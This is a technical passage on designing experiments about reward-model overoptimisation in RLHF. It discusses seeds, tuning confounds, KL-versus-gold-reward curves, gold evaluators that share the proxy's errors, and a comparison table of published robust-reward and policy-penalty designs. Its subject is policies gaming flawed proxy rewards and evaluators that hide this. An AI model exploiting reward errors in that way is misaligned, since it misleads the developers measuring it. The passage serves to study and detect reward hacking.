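An interaction is harder to measure than a difference between two cells because its estimate includes noise from four. If results in each cell vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, five seeds per cell give the interaction a standard error of 0.09. The invented interaction of −0.15 would then have a 95% interval of roughly −0.34 to 0.04. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 16 seeds per cell.

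Each seed should include a newly trained reward model. Wang and colleagues' five seeds vary the policy training against the same proxy reward model, so their error bands leave out differences between reward models. These differences can be large. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the standard error at ρ = 0.4 implies a standard deviation of about 9 accuracy points between reward models trained in the same way.

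That paper's appendix also shows how misleading single runs can be. In one run, robust PPO with ρ = 0.1 beat standard PPO on MT-Bench by 4.9 points, but the gain is only 1.7 points in the table with error bars. The appendix also lists a standard reward model beside each of two distance measures, although standard training uses neither measure. Both models were trained on the same data, without the hh-rlhf subset, but their MT-Bench scores are 75.8 and 73.6. Unless some unrecorded setting changed, retraining alone caused the 2.2-point difference.

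Tuning, like noise, can create a false result. Each cell needs its own β because robust losses change the reward scale. With one shared β, a useful correction could appear harmful, as the worked case on scaling showed. Every cell should also get the same number of trial runs, including trials of different implementations. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* tested two versions of robust PPO, one reweighting rewards or advantages and the other reweighting the policy loss. At ρ = 0.8, they scored 61.0 and 51.9 on MT-Bench, respectively. Choosing the better version after seeing such results gives the robust cells an extra round of tuning.

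### Varying noise, prompts and optimisation

A first grid could randomly flip 0%, 20% and 40% of the preference labels. The 0% condition is needed to show how much the robust loss reduces performance when the labels are already good. At least one other condition should concentrate the errors on one kind of response, since most robust losses assume random flips.

Testing three flip rates with five seeds requires 30 reward models and 60 policies. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* reports that, on a machine with eight H100 processors, training a 2-billion-parameter reward model takes about 6 hours and a PPO run takes 10 minutes. The full grid would therefore take about 190 hours, including only 10 for the policies. But a ten-minute run on 5,000 examples is probably too short to show overoptimisation, so a useful test would need far more training time for the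 policies.

To test prompt shift, developers can leave one topic out of the reward model's data, include it in policy training, and report results for that topic separately. The same paper left topics out of the reward models' data but did not train policies on those models. Trained without hh-rlhf, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the standard reward model scored 78.2 in one run and 79.6 in another on HHH-Alignment, which covers similar topics. The best robust models scored 80.6. When the models were trained without conversations from Chatbot Arena, no robust model beat the standard model's 73.1 on MT-Bench. Given the noise between runs, neither result is strong evidence about whether DRO helps with a missing topic.

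Testing different optimisation strengths takes fewer additional runs, because one long run passes through many of them. Each policy should train well past its peak, with regular checkpoints. Objectives that include a KL penalty also need runs at several values of β, since a strong penalty may stop the policy before any decline begins.

### What to measure

The main plot should show gold reward against KL divergence for all four cells. The peak is the best result available to a developer who knows exactly when to stop. The value after a fixed number of updates shows the result for a developer who doesn't, and the value at equal KL shows whether a method gets more reward for the same divergence from the initial policy. The ranking of the methods can differ across these three measures.

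Comparing policies by their peak scores favours noisy runs. Wang and colleagues evaluated each policy every 5 updates for 300 updates, so each peak is the highest of 61 scores, including the starting model's. Choosing the checkpoint on half of the held-out prompts and scoring it on the other half would remove this advantage. KL depends on response length. If every token changes by the same amount, a response twice as long has twice the total KL, so a policy that learns to write briefly appears to have moved less. Wang and colleagues recorded KL per token and per response, and reporting both makes sense. They also capped responses at 128 tokens, which left little room for a policy to exploit a preference for longer responses.

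Developers should check the reward model's calibration on fresh pairs from the current policy. At several checkpoints, they can group these pairs by predicted preference probability and compare the predictions in each group with independent judgements. In the three-response example, the ensemble's mean scores predict that C beats A 82% of the time, but the true rate is 12%. Pairs from the reference policy seldom reveal this error because few of them include C.

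Human judges, or a model unrelated to the proxy and gold evaluators, should compare each of the four policies with the same opponent. We can't estimate an interaction from Miao and colleagues' head-to-head results for InfoRM because the opponent changes between comparisons. With 400 independent comparisons per policy and win rates near 50%, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes 2,500 comparisons per policy.

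### Why accuracy predicts policy quality poorly

Pan and colleagues correctly argue that errors in the reward model pass directly into policy learning, but average accuracy does not show which errors a policy will exploit. The ensemble's mean scores rank A and B correctly but overrate C, so they are about 83% accurate on pairs of different responses from the reference policy. Training on these scores at β = 0.5 produces a policy with a true value of −0.32. A second reward model, which scores A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at −1, is only 17% accurate because it gets the most common comparison wrong, yet the policy trained on it has a true value of 0.29.

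The less accurate model does less damage because its mistake is between two responses that differ by one point, and it keeps the policy away from C. The first model's accuracy also falls as training proceeds, to about 5% on pairs of different responses from its own optimised policy.

Experiments with language models show a similar mismatch, though the evidence is messy. The appendix of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives these single-run results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

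| Training at both stages | Reward model on RewardBench | Policy on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.3 | 31.3 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 77.6 | 57.8 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 78.8 | 57.0 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 69.1 | 44.3 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 66.8 | 28.1 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 66.4 | 32.9 |

The most accurate reward model is paired with one of the worst policies, and the least accurate with one of the better ones. Across the seven rows, the correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance is only about 0.24. The weak correlation can't be attributed to accuracy alone, because the policy objective changes along with the reward model. The standard policy also scored far below its 2-billion-parameter counterpart, which reached 59.8, so the standard run may have gone wrong.

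*Chasing the Tail* (2025) provides cleaner evidence because it varied where the proxy's errors were and found that errors among high-scoring responses caused the collapse at larger KL.

In the CleanRM tests (2026), by contrast, more accurate reward models produced safer policies. But those policies were trained only briefly, so the held-out labels probably still represented their outputs. Accuracy on fixed pairs seems a reasonable way to reject bad reward models before policy training, but it is much less useful for choosing between good ones that policies will be optimised against for a long time.

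### When the gold evaluator misleads

A gold evaluator that shares the proxy's mistake can hide overoptimisation completely. Suppose it scores A and B correctly but gives C a 1 instead of −1. It then scores the policy that puts 64% on C at 0.96, up from 0.55 for the reference policy, although the true value has fallen from 0.45 to −0.32. It scores the cautious policy trained on the lowest ensemble score at 0.89. The test would therefore rank the damaged policy above the cautious one and make caution look unnecessary.

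The proxies and the evaluator in Wang and colleagues' benchmark may share errors. All of them build on DeBERTa-v3, and the evaluator was trained on the same Anthropic preference data that supplied the training prompts. The largest proxy agreed with the evaluator on 95.2% of pairs without fine-tuning on its labels, which suggests that the two were trained on similar data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when the judge had not been trained on the preference data.

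Another problem is that Wang and colleagues used their gold model for set-up and tuning as well as for the final scores. They searched 25 settings for the growing-budget method alone. If all 25 were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would score about 0.10 above average by luck. Wang and colleagues reran the chosen setting, which should remove some of this luck, but a setting that benefits from the gold model's biases would keep its advantage in every rerun.

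*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* also used a gold reward model when choosing β, but it reports its main results on separate benchmarks, which is safer. A clean design would use one evaluator for labels, another for tuning and a third for the final scores, with people checking a sample. Wang and colleagues saved checkpoints every 20 updates, so an unrelated judge could rescore their policies without retraining.

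The difference between gold and proxy gains is a weaker measure than it looks, because the two reward models have different units. Wang and colleagues report the smallest gap, 1.10, for their full regret method, followed by PPO at 1.15. Halving every gold score would leave the gold model's preferences unchanged, but PPO would then have the smallest gap, at 1.75 against 1.82 for the regret method. Such differences are meaningful only if both models' scores have been fitted to a common set of judgements.

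### Which cells the published designs report

In the table, the reward-model change is a training loss or reward architecture intended to make scores more reliable, and the policy change is a penalty or worst-case objective. Results on different base models count as replication where they serve as repeats.

| Design | Cells reported | Policy size | Replication and compute | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
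| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | Neither; both | 2B and 7B | Error bars for 2B, single runs for 7B; eight H100s, 10 minutes per 2B PPO run | HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench, RewardBench |
| Reward-robust RLHF (Yan and colleagues) | One multi-head reward model with standard and robust objectives | 8B | No error bars; up to 800 updates | 16 benchmarks, mostly knowledge and reasoning |
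| InfoRM with latent penalty (Miao and colleagues) | Neither; reward model only; both | 7B to 8B | Four base models | GPT-4 comparisons |
| PET with KL penalty | All four | 1B | Two seeds for two of the cells; 64 samples per prompt to train the reward model | 32B Qwen judge |
| Regret optimisation (Wang and colleagues) | Neither; policy only | 0.5B | Five seeds; two RTX A6000s per run, 300 updates | Separate reward model, also used in set-up |
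| CleanRM (Pan and colleagues) | Neither; reward model only | 8B Qwen, and a Llama model | 20 updates per policy | Language model judging safety |

Only PET tests all four combinations of a standard or robust reward model with or without a policy safeguard, and its safeguard is the ordinary KL penalty. Among studies using a more specialised penalty, Miao and colleagues come closest to the full comparison, but they did not train a policy with that penalty and a standard reward model. The tests of AdvPO and of Coste and colleagues' ensembles used deliberately flipped labels, but every reward model in them was trained with the ordinary logistic loss. RPO and POWER combine reward modelling and policy optimisation in one training run, so they have no separate halves to compare.

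The appendices of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* add results for a larger model and a second implementation of PPO, but every robust run still uses the same ρ for reward modelling and policy optimisation. Both kinds of reward model already exist, so testing each half alone would need only one standard PPO run with a robust reward model and one robust PPO run with a standard reward model. With the 2-billion-parameter model, these two runs would take about 20 minutes in total.

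Wang and colleagues' comparison includes a method labelled InfoRM. Their appendix shows that the policy's reward in this method came from the standard proxy, and a small InfoRM model supplied only a penalty. The method therefore doesn't test the condition with only a robust reward model, and its low score is no evidence against InfoRM as a source of rewards.

### Reading the curves

When the combination underperforms, the shape of the curve of gold score against KL divergence narrows down the cause, as long as the gold evaluator is independent of the proxy.

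- With excessive caution, gold reward levels off below the unpenalised run at the same KL, and doesn't turn down. If C truly deserved a 4, the policy trained on the lowest ensemble score would have a true value of 0.89 at a KL of 0.36, while the policy trained on the mean would reach 1.57 at a KL of 0.31. Weakening the uncertainty penalty should raise the curve.
- When all the reward models share an error, proxy reward keeps rising, gold reward peaks and falls, and ensemble disagreement stays low. A larger disagreement penalty barely changes the curve. A larger β delays the fall, but only new labels or a different kind of evaluator can correct the scores.
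- If mislabelled pairs have reversed the ranking of common responses, gold reward can fall from the start. If the reward model scores B one point above A, for example, the true value drops from 0.45 to 0.41 at a KL of only 0.01. With the overrated C, it rises slightly before falling. Relabelling a few hundred pairs from the reference policy should expose the reversal.
- With an ordinary KL penalty, poor scaling leaves the curve in place and changes how far along it the policy travels. If two cells' curves overlap but one stops much earlier, retuning β should bring their end points together. Random label flips look similar, but retuning recovers only part of the loss because they don't shrink every gap equally. A wrongly scaled uncertainty penalty can move the curve itself.
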